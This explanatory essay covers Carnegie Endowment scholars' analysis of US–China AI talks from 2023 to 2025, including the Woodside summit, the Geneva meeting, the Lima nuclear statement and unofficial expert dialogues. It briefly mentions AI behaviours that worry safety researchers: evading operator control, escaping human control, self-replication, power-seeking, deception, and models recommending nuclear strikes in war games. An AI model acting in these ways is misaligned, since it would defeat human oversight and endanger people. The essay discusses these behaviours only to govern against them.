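# The Carnegie Endowment on US–China AI dialogue, 2023–2025

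## Carnegie and the Woodside agreement of November 2023

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a think tank in Washington whose scholars study and sometimes organize talks between the United States and China about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The two countries build the world's most advanced AI systems and compete hard over them. In November 2023 their presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, met at Woodside, California, and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts outside government also held their own talks. From the start, one Carnegie researcher argued that the two countries should exchange information first and leave binding agreements for later.

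### Carnegie and its authors

The Carnegie Endowment, founded in 1910, has more than 200 experts, offices in Washington and California, and centers in Beirut, Berlin, Brussels, New Delhi and East Asia. It takes no policy positions, and its research reflects only the views of its authors. "Carnegie's view" of US–China AI talks therefore means what a handful of people there have written.

Matt Sheehan has written the most on the subject. He lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, including a period as the first China correspondent of the *World Post*, and he reads and speaks Mandarin. After his return, he led research on Chinese technology at another think tank, MacroPolo, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Matt Sheehan* page. Scott Singer, who has a doctorate in international relations from Oxford, works on the governance of the most capable AI models. According to the Carnegie Endowment's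 *Scott Singer* page, he was lead writer of a report for California's governor that informed SB 53, the first US law on the development of such models. He also convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts.

The Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative* page describes the project that Sheehan and Singer direct together. Its staff analyze China's AI industry and regulation using Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data. They also bring American, Chinese and other experts together for dialogue and try to increase the number of analysts who understand Chinese AI. This work gives the directors first-hand knowledge of how such talks go, but also a stake in them, which is relevant when they recommend more dialogue.

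### Tracks, readouts, extreme risks and export controls

Diplomats classify international talks by who takes part. Track one dialogue is between governments, track two is between experts who do not represent their governments, and track 1.5 brings together outside experts and officials speaking in a personal capacity. Staff of the US Institute of Peace (USIP) say track 1.5 lets officials go beyond their talking points and try out ideas before these enter the policy process. Both unofficial formats can also keep a channel open when governments have stopped speaking. The USIP staff say these formats work best when participants report what they learn to officials.

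After an official meeting, each government publishes its own summary, called a readout. Each side chooses what to include, so the two readouts often differ. When the meeting is closed, these differences are some of the best public evidence of what each side wanted.

"Extreme risks" are large-scale harms from advanced AI, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, gives two examples of capabilities that developers should test for: discovering novel pathogens and deliberately evading a human operator's control. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by leading technical and policy figures in the US and China. They found experts in each country concerned about artificial general intelligence,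 AI systems that escape human control, and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Because they looked at prominent people's public statements, their work doesn't establish how common these concerns were.

Export controls are the US rules that restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rule of October 2022 restricted chips above certain performance thresholds, as well as foreign-made manufacturing equipment, such as lithography machines, that had American content. The Commerce Department soon judged the thresholds too loose. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* explains that officials found China could still buy chips that trained AI models almost as well as the best ones. On 17 October 2023, 29 days before the presidents met, the department issued a stricter rule. It added technical parameters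 to close the workarounds, covered more types of manufacturing equipment, and applied to more destination countries (Gupta 2024, *US-China Relations*). On the same day, the department added Chinese AI chip companies, including Biren Technology, to its Entity List, so it will normally refuse licenses for sales to them.

### What Biden and Xi agreed

Expectations before the summit exceeded the result. *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* (Patrick, Magnier and Wang, *South China Morning Post*) cited unnamed sources who said the pledge would cover drones and the control of nuclear warheads. In Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023), Sheehan said such a deal would be significant, especially on the nuclear side. He added that American diplomats had approached China about military AI before and felt they "had gotten burned" because the Chinese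 side did not seem to engage seriously. Semafor's own sources expected something smaller, a channel for track one or track 1.5 discussions. The journalist Bill Bishop, also cited there, thought Beijing wanted to use such a channel "to complain about tech controls."

The doubters had good reasons. Tong Zhao, another Carnegie scholar, said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) that the two sides "may not be there yet" on a formal agreement. Several experts regarded a statement on nuclear weapons as the easiest item available, but even that was giving Washington trouble with other governments. That same week Bonnie Jenkins, a senior State Department official, explained why the United States had dropped a passage on human control of nuclear decisions from its non-binding declaration on military AI. Some countries had found the subject too unsettled,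 and Washington did not want the passage to keep them from signing.

Biden and Xi met for about four hours on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco, during a week of Asia-Pacific summit meetings. That afternoon, Biden presented three results to the press: renewed cooperation against the fentanyl trade, restored contact between the two militaries, and talks on AI. On the third, he said "we're going to get our experts together" to discuss risk and safety issues, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023). He named no date, agenda or lead agency. Neither government's readout included a ban on AI in weapons.

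The two readouts have little in common on AI beyond the fact of the talks. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has only one sentence on AI, but that sentence does state a purpose. In it, the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through government talks.

*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, never attaches the words "risk" or "safety" to AI. It mentions the agreement to hold AI talks in the same sentence as the new working group on counternarcotics, presenting both as examples of "dialogue and cooperation" in various areas. Elsewhere, Xi groups AI with climate change as an emerging field in which the two countries have common interests, and lists it with law enforcement and science and technology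 as a subject for joint work. In the Chinese account, Biden also describes AI as an area for closer cooperation.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters after the summit that it had produced more than 20 results. He listed the AI talks under "global governance", beside climate, rather than with the military and security items (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Speaks to the Press about the Summit Meeting*, 2023). The state news agency, Xinhua, also announced the agreement separately in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a two-sentence notice that does not give the purpose of the talks.

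The two readouts differ on AI but match almost phrase for phrase on climate and the military channels, which suggests that diplomats had settled common language on those subjects beforehand. On AI, they had apparently agreed on little beyond holding talks. The difference in framing also had practical consequences, because general cooperation on technology could include trade in chips, which an agenda limited to the risks of advanced systems would leave out. Xi was concerned about chips, and in the Chinese readout he objected that American export controls "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests" and asked Washington to lift its sanctions. In the American readout, Biden answered that the United States would keep its advanced technology from being used against its own security.

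Outside analysts guessed at what the readouts omitted. Gupta wrote some weeks later that the talks aimed to set rules to keep unsupervised AI from commanding critical weapons, especially nuclear ones. Some officials may have hoped for this, but it appears in neither readout.

### Sheehan's two recommendations

Carnegie published its scholars' reactions the next day in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan 2023). Each wrote and signed a separate part, Yukon Huang on the economy, Isaac Kardon on the military and Sheehan on AI. Sheehan called the AI agreement "a modest deliverable". The governments had promised formal discussions without making their form or substance clear, and he judged the Chinese statement vaguer than the American one. He then gave Washington two pieces of advice on getting the most from the promise.

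Sheehan first urged American officials to track who was in charge of AI in China. Ministries and agencies in Beijing were pushing different approaches to regulation, and the top leadership had sent mixed messages about which of them would lead abroad. Sheehan named two contenders. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had taken the lead in writing the country's AI rules and was the main author of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced the month before. The Ministry of Science and Technology had led the Chinese delegation to Britain's AI Safety Summit at the start of November. Sheehan wrote that the two had different capabilities and concerns, and that American negotiators needed to be clear about those of whichever one they faced.

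He did not spell out those differences in the article, but he wrote in 2026 that China's early AI regulations dealt mainly with how AI creates and spreads information online. Officials with that background could presumably explain a great deal about registering models and testing them for forbidden content, but less about whether a model can help design a pathogen. An American delegation that prepared for one kind of counterpart and met the other could waste the meeting. Beijing did not quickly choose one body over the other. Both sent officials to Geneva six months later, along with four other Chinese government and party bodies, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024).

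Sheehan also recommended that Washington use the talks first to build mutual awareness, so that each country knows what rules, tests and safeguards the other applies to its AI systems, and to exchange technical and regulatory best practices. He advised against making formal, binding agreements the main goal.

Sheehan argued that a dialogue would do the most good by helping both countries understand and improve domestic AI rules, because these affect developers more than international agreements do. Agreements such as the Bletchley Declaration, which both countries had just signed in Britain, have symbolic force and can raise money and attention for research into the risks. But when governments turn the results of that research into requirements, each will probably do so through its own regulations. Sheehan gave two examples of the "hard constraints" that were already changing how developers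 worked: the Chinese regulations and technical standards, and the executive order on AI that Biden had signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to notify the government when they trained models that posed security risks, and to share their safety test results.

Scientists and policymakers in both countries were still working out how to regulate AI. Sheehan thought dialogue could influence them most during such a period of "policy plasticity", before either country had settled on an approach.

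One of the two constraints he treated as hard was Biden's order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, on his first day back in office. This weakens the claim that domestic rules are the firm part of AI governance, at least in the United States, where a president can revoke a predecessor's order with a signature. It does not make a strong case for international agreements instead, because there was little prospect of a binding one in 2023, and an informal understanding between two presidents would have been just as easy to drop.

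The revocation arguably makes mutual awareness more useful, since the rules each side needs to know about can change suddenly, but it also shows how quickly that knowledge becomes outdated. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents to find subjects the two countries could discuss. They finished the analysis in June 2024, and by the time the paper appeared a year later, they had to add a note that the Biden order, a significant part of their discussion, had been revoked. They did see continuity between administrations in other respects, including export controls and a limited willingness to negotiate with Beijing. Sheehan kept to the 2023 advice and in 2026 developed it into an approach he calls "AI safety in parallel".

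### Kardon's doubt about military channels

Kardon, then a senior fellow for China studies at Carnegie, was less hopeful about what talking could achieve. He discussed the second of Biden's results, the two governments' agreement to resume talks on defense policy and safety at sea, and telephone calls between regional commanders. Kardon welcomed this but pointed out that none of the channels was new. He wrote that Beijing habitually cuts off military contacts to show displeasure with American actions in other areas, then offers to restore them as a concession. It had last cut them off in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

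Biden had told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to answer each other's calls. Kardon called it "a heroic assumption" that the Chinese military would pick up the phone in a crisis, and past experience supports his doubt. The two countries agreed on a defense telephone link in 2008, added video in 2015 and set up a cybercrime hotline in 2016, but according to an article in War on the Rocks, a security affairs journal, these channels generally failed to work as Washington had expected when tensions rose. Gupta reports that Xi himself refused a call from Biden in February 2023, just after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon. Gupta also reports early signs of improvement after Woodside, including a video call between the two countries' top generals that December, though that call did not take place during a crisis.

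Kardon argued that better communication can prevent an accident from growing into an unwanted fight, but does little about deliberate escalation when the two sides' interests conflict. They conflict over the seas and airspace near China, where Washington insists on its right to operate and Beijing claims jurisdiction. He thought that another incident like the 2001 collision of an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter would be nearly impossible to defuse.

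He was writing about ships and aircraft, and his argument applies only partly to AI. A crisis hotline has to work when relations are at their worst, but officials can compare testing methods on any ordinary day, so the objection is weaker against Sheehan's modest exchange of information than against an AI hotline. Beijing's habit of suspending contacts threatens both. In August 2022 it broke off talks on climate and counternarcotics along with the military ones, and Chinese officials grouped AI with climate and counternarcotics at Woodside.

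## The Geneva meeting and the nuclear statement of 2024

The talks promised at Woodside took six months to arrange. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, worked on them with Wang Yi in Bangkok in January 2024, according to the White House's *Background Press Call on Administration Travel to China* (2024). In April, Wang and Secretary of State Antony Blinken agreed in Beijing to go ahead, and the two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May.

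### What Washington ruled out

American officials spent the days before the meeting lowering expectations. On a press call covered in Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), they said the talks would deal with risk and safety, especially in advanced systems, and would not focus on "any particular deliverables". They ruled out joint research and technical collaboration of any kind. They added that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", which meant the export controls would stay. *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals* (Capelouto, 2024) reported that there would be no joint statement either. The Americans wanted to exchange views on technical risks and state their concerns, one of which was the Chinese military's growing interest in AI, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024).

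Washington had therefore ruled out the subject Xi cared about most before the meeting began. Beijing still had a reason to attend. A China specialist at Carnegie, whom Capelouto quoted without naming, thought China wanted to strengthen its reputation as "a responsible power" ready to lead in international governance. A meeting can do that even if it produces no agreement.

### The delegations and their readouts

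Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American side. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security on the National Security Council staff, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The rest of the delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting for China. The White House statement lists five other Chinese bodies: the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the state planning agency and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Neither of the two agencies Sheehan had seen as contenders to lead on AI abroad took the chair.

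The Japan Times reported that roughly nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel. The next day each government published its own readout.

In the American account, the two sides "exchanged perspectives on their respective approaches to AI safety and risk management" in a "candid and constructive" discussion. The American side also complained that China, among others, was misusing AI. Keaten and Chan (2024) pointed out in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that the spokesperson did not explain what kind of misuse.

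Yang's department posted the Chinese readout on its WeChat blog, and the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024) translated it. China called for the United Nations to play the leading role in governing AI, which Keaten and Chan observed could sideline the United States. It also objected sternly to American "restrictions and pressure" on AI. Besides chips, its grievances included Biden's August 2023 order to restrict American investment in China's AI industry.

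The Chinese readout differed slightly from the one after Woodside, which had not used the word "risk" about AI. This time both sides presented their views of the technology's risks and recognized that its development "also poses risks". A second Geopolitechs post took both sides' polite adjectives as a good sign and predicted another round of talks.

### Why the meeting produced little

Singer's explanation, in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), is that the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI." By his account, the Americans brought technical experts for a detailed discussion of the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted to get export controls lifted.

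Four people who were in the room gave a similar account to the *Los Angeles Times* for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegation dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Sullivan, who had helped arrange the talks, told the paper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He believed Xi and Wang sincerely wanted a channel on AI but felt far less urgency than Washington did. He thought Chinese officials were less convinced that artificial general intelligence was coming, so loss of control seemed abstract to them.

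Singer's description of the Chinese delegation does not fit easily with the American list of attendees. The Cyberspace Administration writes China's AI rules, and the science and industry ministries also deal directly with the technology. On paper, China sent more technical agencies than the United States did. The Americans whose names are public were not laboratory scientists either. Chhabra, Center and Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, worked on technology within the security and diplomatic services.

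But the list names institutions, not people. If about nine officials represented six Chinese bodies, most of these had one or two seats, and a ministry can fill its seat with someone from its international office. The chair was a diplomat responsible for relations with America, with no technology portfolio. Singer may therefore be right about who did the talking, though it goes too far to say that China simply sent the wrong kind of official. His account of what the Chinese side wanted to discuss is more reliable. The four participants support it, as does China's readout from the following day.

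His account also leaves out Washington's share of the responsibility. American officials had announced in advance that they would use the meeting to complain about Chinese conduct, and they did. They had also refused to negotiate on export controls, as they were entitled to do, but they should have expected the Chinese to protest about the controls. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026 that past efforts at AI talks had "devolved into energetic airings of grievances". Kimmel did not single out one side for blame, and the two Geneva readouts support his description, since each includes a complaint.

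Remler doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in the extreme risks as they appeared. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that China trails at the frontier because it lacks computing power rather than because it has chosen other goals. If he is right, the Chinese may have called the risks academic partly as a bargaining position, which better technical briefings would not have changed. The evidence can't settle this because nearly all the detailed accounts come from Americans, most of them speaking in 2026, when Washington was deciding whether to try again. No Chinese participant has given a comparable public account.

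Sullivan has also described Geneva more favorably. In Sullivan (2026), *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, he conceded that the meeting "didn't produce any significant results" but said the two sides had identified critical areas of risk that needed further work. Neither readout lists such areas. If the delegations did agree on a list, a second meeting was the natural place to discuss it.

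### The second round that never took place

Both governments said they wanted a second round of AI talks. Sullivan flew to Beijing at the end of August 2024 for his fifth meeting with Wang, and told reporters there that they had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks", according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). The Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout, *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), records an agreement to hold the second round "at an appropriate time". The same sentence mentions a video call between military commanders. By November the White House was welcoming contacts that had taken place between those commanders, but the second round of AI talks still had no date.

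Neither government has said publicly why. The two sides were still arguing over technology in Beijing, where Wang urged the United States to stop suppressing China in trade and science, and Sullivan described a "vigorous give-and-take" on American restrictions that ended without agreement on some points. The American election was ten weeks away, and Beijing may have seen little reason to hurry into a technical exchange with officials who might soon leave office. This is a guess, but it fits Sullivan's later remark that the Chinese regarded the dialogue as a long-term process.

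The reason the dialogue did not continue is clearer from January 2025 onward. Sullivan told the *Los Angeles Times* that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue it, but that they took a much more hands-off view of AI and "didn't seem particularly interested in it". In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, confirms that Geneva remained the last official AI dialogue for more than two years and calls the gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

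The channel lapsed because nobody set a date under Biden and the next American administration did not want it. Beijing did not cut it off, although Kardon had warned the day after Woodside about Beijing's habit of cutting off contacts.

### The nuclear statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time on 16 November 2024, in Lima, Peru, eleven days after Trump won the election. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which China had never done before.

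In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, said that the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to total human control over nuclear weapons, and that Britain and France had done the same. According to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*, he invited China and Russia to follow, so that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council would share the norm.

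Sheehan had recommended the same step three months earlier in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024), suggesting that officials commit to keeping nuclear weapons under human control as a first gesture. "It's not a huge sacrifice, but is meaningful symbolism," he said. After Woodside, he had urged a patient exchange of information. Of the two proposals, the governments managed to carry out the nuclear commitment.

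Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints the two governments' summaries together. The nuclear sentence is almost identical in both, but the surrounding text differs. In the American version, the presidents affirmed the need to "address the risks of AI systems" and improve AI safety. The Chinese version mentions only international cooperation and "AI for good and for all" at that point, so the mention of risk that had appeared after Geneva was gone again. It also lacks the American sentence on developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Diplomats had evidently negotiated the nuclear sentence word by word and left each government to write much of the rest. Xi was also still complaining about chips. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that he used his opening remarks in Lima to criticize the American policy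 of "small yard, high fences", Washington's own name for tight controls on a narrow set of technologies.

In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan presented the statement as a simple principle from which the two countries could start. He said that nobody had been about to hand nuclear weapons to AI, but he saw a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. When a reporter asked what had changed since China's recent refusal to join a declaration in Seoul that excluded AI from nuclear launches, Sullivan would not speak for Beijing. He also had no assurance that Trump would keep to the agreement.

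Sullivan has since argued that the statement was harder to get than it looks. "With the Chinese government, there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit," he wrote in 2026. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China had to accept a visible difference with Moscow. Sullivan has an interest in making his achievement look difficult, but China's refusal in Seoul supports his account. His account is also compatible with Sheehan's judgment, because China gave up little militarily and its sacrifice was diplomatic. The pledge required no change in any weapon or procedure. Kimmel later asked seven former American officials which AI topics a government dialogue could make progress on, and nuclear risk was one of only two that they rated as more likely than not to succeed. The sample was small, however, and the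 officials already knew about the Lima statement.

### Did Geneva prepare the statement?

The Geneva talks look much less like a failure if they led to the Lima statement. The American readout from Lima implies that they did, describing the leaders' affirmations on AI as "building on a candid and constructive dialogue". Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) likewise treats the statement as the most significant advance from the bilateral discussions.

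Press reports disagree about whether the subject came up in Geneva. An American official, asked beforehand whether the nuclear issue would have priority, told Reuters only to expect "a discussion of the full range of risks" (Martina and Hunnicutt, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*). Capelouto wrote that AI in nuclear arsenals was probably not on the agenda. After Lima, VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reported a general belief that the talks had not touched on it. But the Japan Times reported later in May that officials on both sides had stressed a shared wish to prevent "a computer-triggered nuclear war". The subject probably did come up, since the Japan Times report is the best of these sources on the point. It was published after the meeting and includes details, such as a broken coffee machine, that must have come from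 someone who was there.

The dates suggest that the statement did not originate in Geneva, even if the subject was raised there. Sullivan says the statement took more than a year to negotiate. Counting back from Lima, negotiations would have begun around the time of Woodside or earlier, at least six months before the delegations met in Geneva. His remark in Lima, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside", also suggests that Washington had wanted it at that earlier meeting.

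A smaller group may have done some of the work. Kimmel mentions that the two governments launched a working group in 2024 on "nuclear command and control issues", but he gives no dates or members, and neither government's Lima readout refers to it. heise online's *USA and China* reports that Beijing canceled a meeting of a working group on nuclear arms control that July, in protest at an American arms sale to Taiwan, but this may or may not be the same group. Either way, it is most likely that senior officials pursued the sentence from late 2023 onward and that the Geneva delegations discussed the danger without drafting the sentence. The success in Lima therefore gives little support to large interagency meetings on AI in general, and more to having senior officials repeat a narrow request for a year.

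### What the statement leaves out

The 2024 statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Before that, satellites and radars have to detect a possible attack, analysts have to judge whether it is real, and officers have to set out the options for a leader who may have only minutes to choose. AI could be used in each of these steps while a human still gave the order. If an AI system wrongly classified a harmless signal as a missile launch, or ranked a nuclear strike first among the options, the leader would still control the decision but would make it on bad information.

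*AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2025), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, draws this distinction between the decision itself and AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the wider network that carries warnings up and orders down. Some accounts of the agreement blur it. The *Los Angeles Times* wrote that both sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a far larger promise. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear Is Just the Tip* supports the concern about advice, noting that AI models have tended to suggest nuclear weapons in war games. The American readout's sentence on prudence in military AI came closest to covering these earlier steps, but the Chinese readout omits it.

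The statement is also not binding. Before the Woodside summit, Breaking Defense saw no sign that either country would accept a binding limit on its use of AI, and noted that an American president arguably could not agree to one without Congress. The Center for AI Policy adds that a formal agreement would have to define autonomy and, ideally, include every nuclear state. Russia is the most obvious absentee, given its opposition to similar wording elsewhere. Carnegie's nuclear specialists, including Tong Zhao and James Acton, do not appear to have published a response to the statement, although Carnegie has worked with scholars in Shanghai on a report about nuclear command.

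Neither country can check whether the other is keeping its word, and the presidents set up no procedure for trying. Sullivan acknowledges that AI agreements are generally hard to verify, because inspectors can count missiles and warheads, which have detectable signatures, but can't count algorithms or discern everything an algorithm can do. Human control depends on internal procedures and software inside each military's most secret systems. Kimmel recalls a similar promise from 2015, when Xi agreed with the Obama administration that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The deal depended on judging intent, which neither side trusted the other to do, and it did not last long.

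## Unofficial dialogues and Chinese views of AI risk

American and Chinese experts kept meeting while their governments failed to arrange a second official meeting. These unofficial "track two" talks let them take up matters that officials cannot or will not discuss in public, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The officials in Geneva had complaints to deliver about chips and misuse, but a professor can leave those aside and ask how the other country tests a model for dangerous abilities.

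Experts can also explore new issues before governments have fully worked out their positions. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has done so in its long-running dialogue with Tsinghua University, according to its *From Geneva* (2026). An analyst writing for China-US Focus credits past exchanges with clarifying terms, reviewing case studies and, most usefully, running simulations. Still, Ryan Hass of Brookings said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that he had heard skepticism about such talks both in government and since leaving it. One obvious reason is that the participants cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf.

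### How the talks work and what can go wrong

In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) set out how to run talks on catastrophic AI risk that include American and Chinese participants. They had limited experience of such talks and drew on mediators' handbooks and earlier meetings, especially the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms control.

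Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Organizers may also keep some names private, though this makes the talks less credible. They think the best participants will look beyond official positions and have good connections to the institutions the talks are meant to influence. They expect the Chinese side to have closer ties to its government than the American side has. A Chinese professor may therefore be better able to get an idea to government officials but less free to speak.

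Facilitators can clear up misunderstandings. Guest and colleagues repeat a mediator's story about two groups that each thought their own politics were messy and the other side's were orderly, so each waited for the other to move first. The deadlock ended when the mediator pointed this out.

Confidential talks can still produce a public text. In October 2025, American and Chinese former officials, academics and business people spent four days in Beijing on the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy. The discussions were off the record, but the organizers published a consensus agreement with a list of the delegates (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement*, 2025). Outsiders could see what the group accepted without learning who had argued for what. Guest and colleagues think such texts could also help with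 AI safety, because developers or officials in one country may skip precautions if they assume the other country will not take them, and a joint statement by experts from both weakens that assumption.

The talks can also do harm. Hearing how dangerous a powerful AI system could be may make listeners more eager to build one, which Guest and colleagues say they have seen happen. Participants may lose influence at home for dealing with an adversary. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because it took money from Cyrus Eaton, whom many thought sympathetic to communism. The Johnson administration kept its distance from the group because it feared political attack.

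Officials may worry most about the spread of know-how. In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It makes the model easier to steer and so safer, but also more useful, including to a rival's military. Participants might also reveal the capabilities or weaknesses of their country's systems. Guest and Williams therefore suggest topics that need no secret technical detail, such as lessons from regulation, outside audits of models, and "red lines" that developers should not cross. Their list overlaps heavily with the exchange of rules and practices that Sheehan had proposed after Woodside. Guest and Williams did not analyze espionage against the participants.

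### Carnegie's own dialogues

Carnegie's best-documented dialogue in this area began in 2017 and was about hacking rather than AI. Its experts worked for four years with a team from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a foreign policy think tank. They held working meetings in Washington and Beijing, two larger seminars in China and more than ten online. They consulted, among others, a retired deputy commander of US Cyber Command and a scholar at the Chinese military's National Defense University. The Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for the Endowment's work, and the China-United States Exchange Foundation supported the Shanghai institute's.

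The teams drafted *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues 2021) in English, then translated, revised and proofread it word by word to publish it in English and Chinese. The paper concerns cyber intrusions into nuclear command networks. An officer who finds an intruder in such a network can't easily tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to disable the network. In a crisis, the fear of losing the ability to retaliate creates pressure to strike first.

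The experts published their disagreements. The Chinese participants generally welcomed a formal promise to stay out of each other's core nuclear command systems, while most of the Americans thought it inadvisable or impractical. The Americans wanted each government to control hackers who used its territory or tools, but the Chinese doubted that this was feasible in the political climate. Levite and colleagues also write that Chinese officials think the two sides must build trust before they can settle concrete disputes, whereas American officials think concrete steps build trust. These disagreements are arguably more useful to a negotiator than a consensus, because they show in advance where official talks would stall.

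The two teams kept working while relations between their governments got much worse. There is no public sign that either government adopted their proposals, which included having senior leaders approve any cyber operation against the other country's nuclear command. The paper treats AI mainly as a technology that will make nuclear command networks harder to understand.

Far less is known about the dialogues that Singer convenes between American and Chinese AI experts. Carnegie does not appear to have published their dates, participants, funders or conclusions. Such secrecy is normal and may make the dialogues possible, but it means outsiders cannot judge whether the talks have changed anyone's mind in China or the United States.

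### Brookings–Tsinghua and the scientists' dialogues

Brookings runs its dialogue on AI and national security with Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads the center. Brookings attributes the dialogue's survival to mutual interest rather than mutual trust. The dialogue has produced a pair of parallel glossaries of AI terms, according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year by Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that tracks Chinese work on AI safety and convenes its own discussions.

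The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior computer scientists from China and the West and focus on catastrophic risk. They first met in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines for AI systems: copying themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving people. The signatories included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer. In Venice in September 2024, the participants called for coordination between national regulators, safety frameworks for developers and international funding for safety research.

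Such meetings were still rare. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted eight track 1.5 or track two dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to May 2024, only two of which focused on the safety of the most advanced systems. The number of dialogues has since grown, but Concordia AI's count is still the most recent careful one.

ITU credits statements by such groups with informing later official negotiations, but their influence on talks between Washington and Beijing is hard to trace. The one specific AI commitment Biden and Xi made, on the decision to use nuclear weapons, was not among the five red lines. A contributor to the website of Tsinghua CISS, the center that works with Brookings, argued in 2026 that experts had already discussed many of the technical questions and that the main obstacle was political. If so, more expert meetings will help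 only to the extent that the governments come to share the experts' concern.

### Sheehan's evidence that concern was growing

The Chinese officials in Geneva reportedly dismissed fears of runaway AI as academic. Three months later, Sheehan (2024) argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that Chinese scientists increasingly took such fears seriously and that the concern was starting to reach the leadership.

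Sheehan began with Wen Gao, who directs a major AI laboratory. In a 2021 paper on the danger of an intelligence explosion, Gao and his co-authors wrote that without countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic." Western researchers had made the argument before, but Gao's position caught Sheehan's attention because Gao was then the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body.

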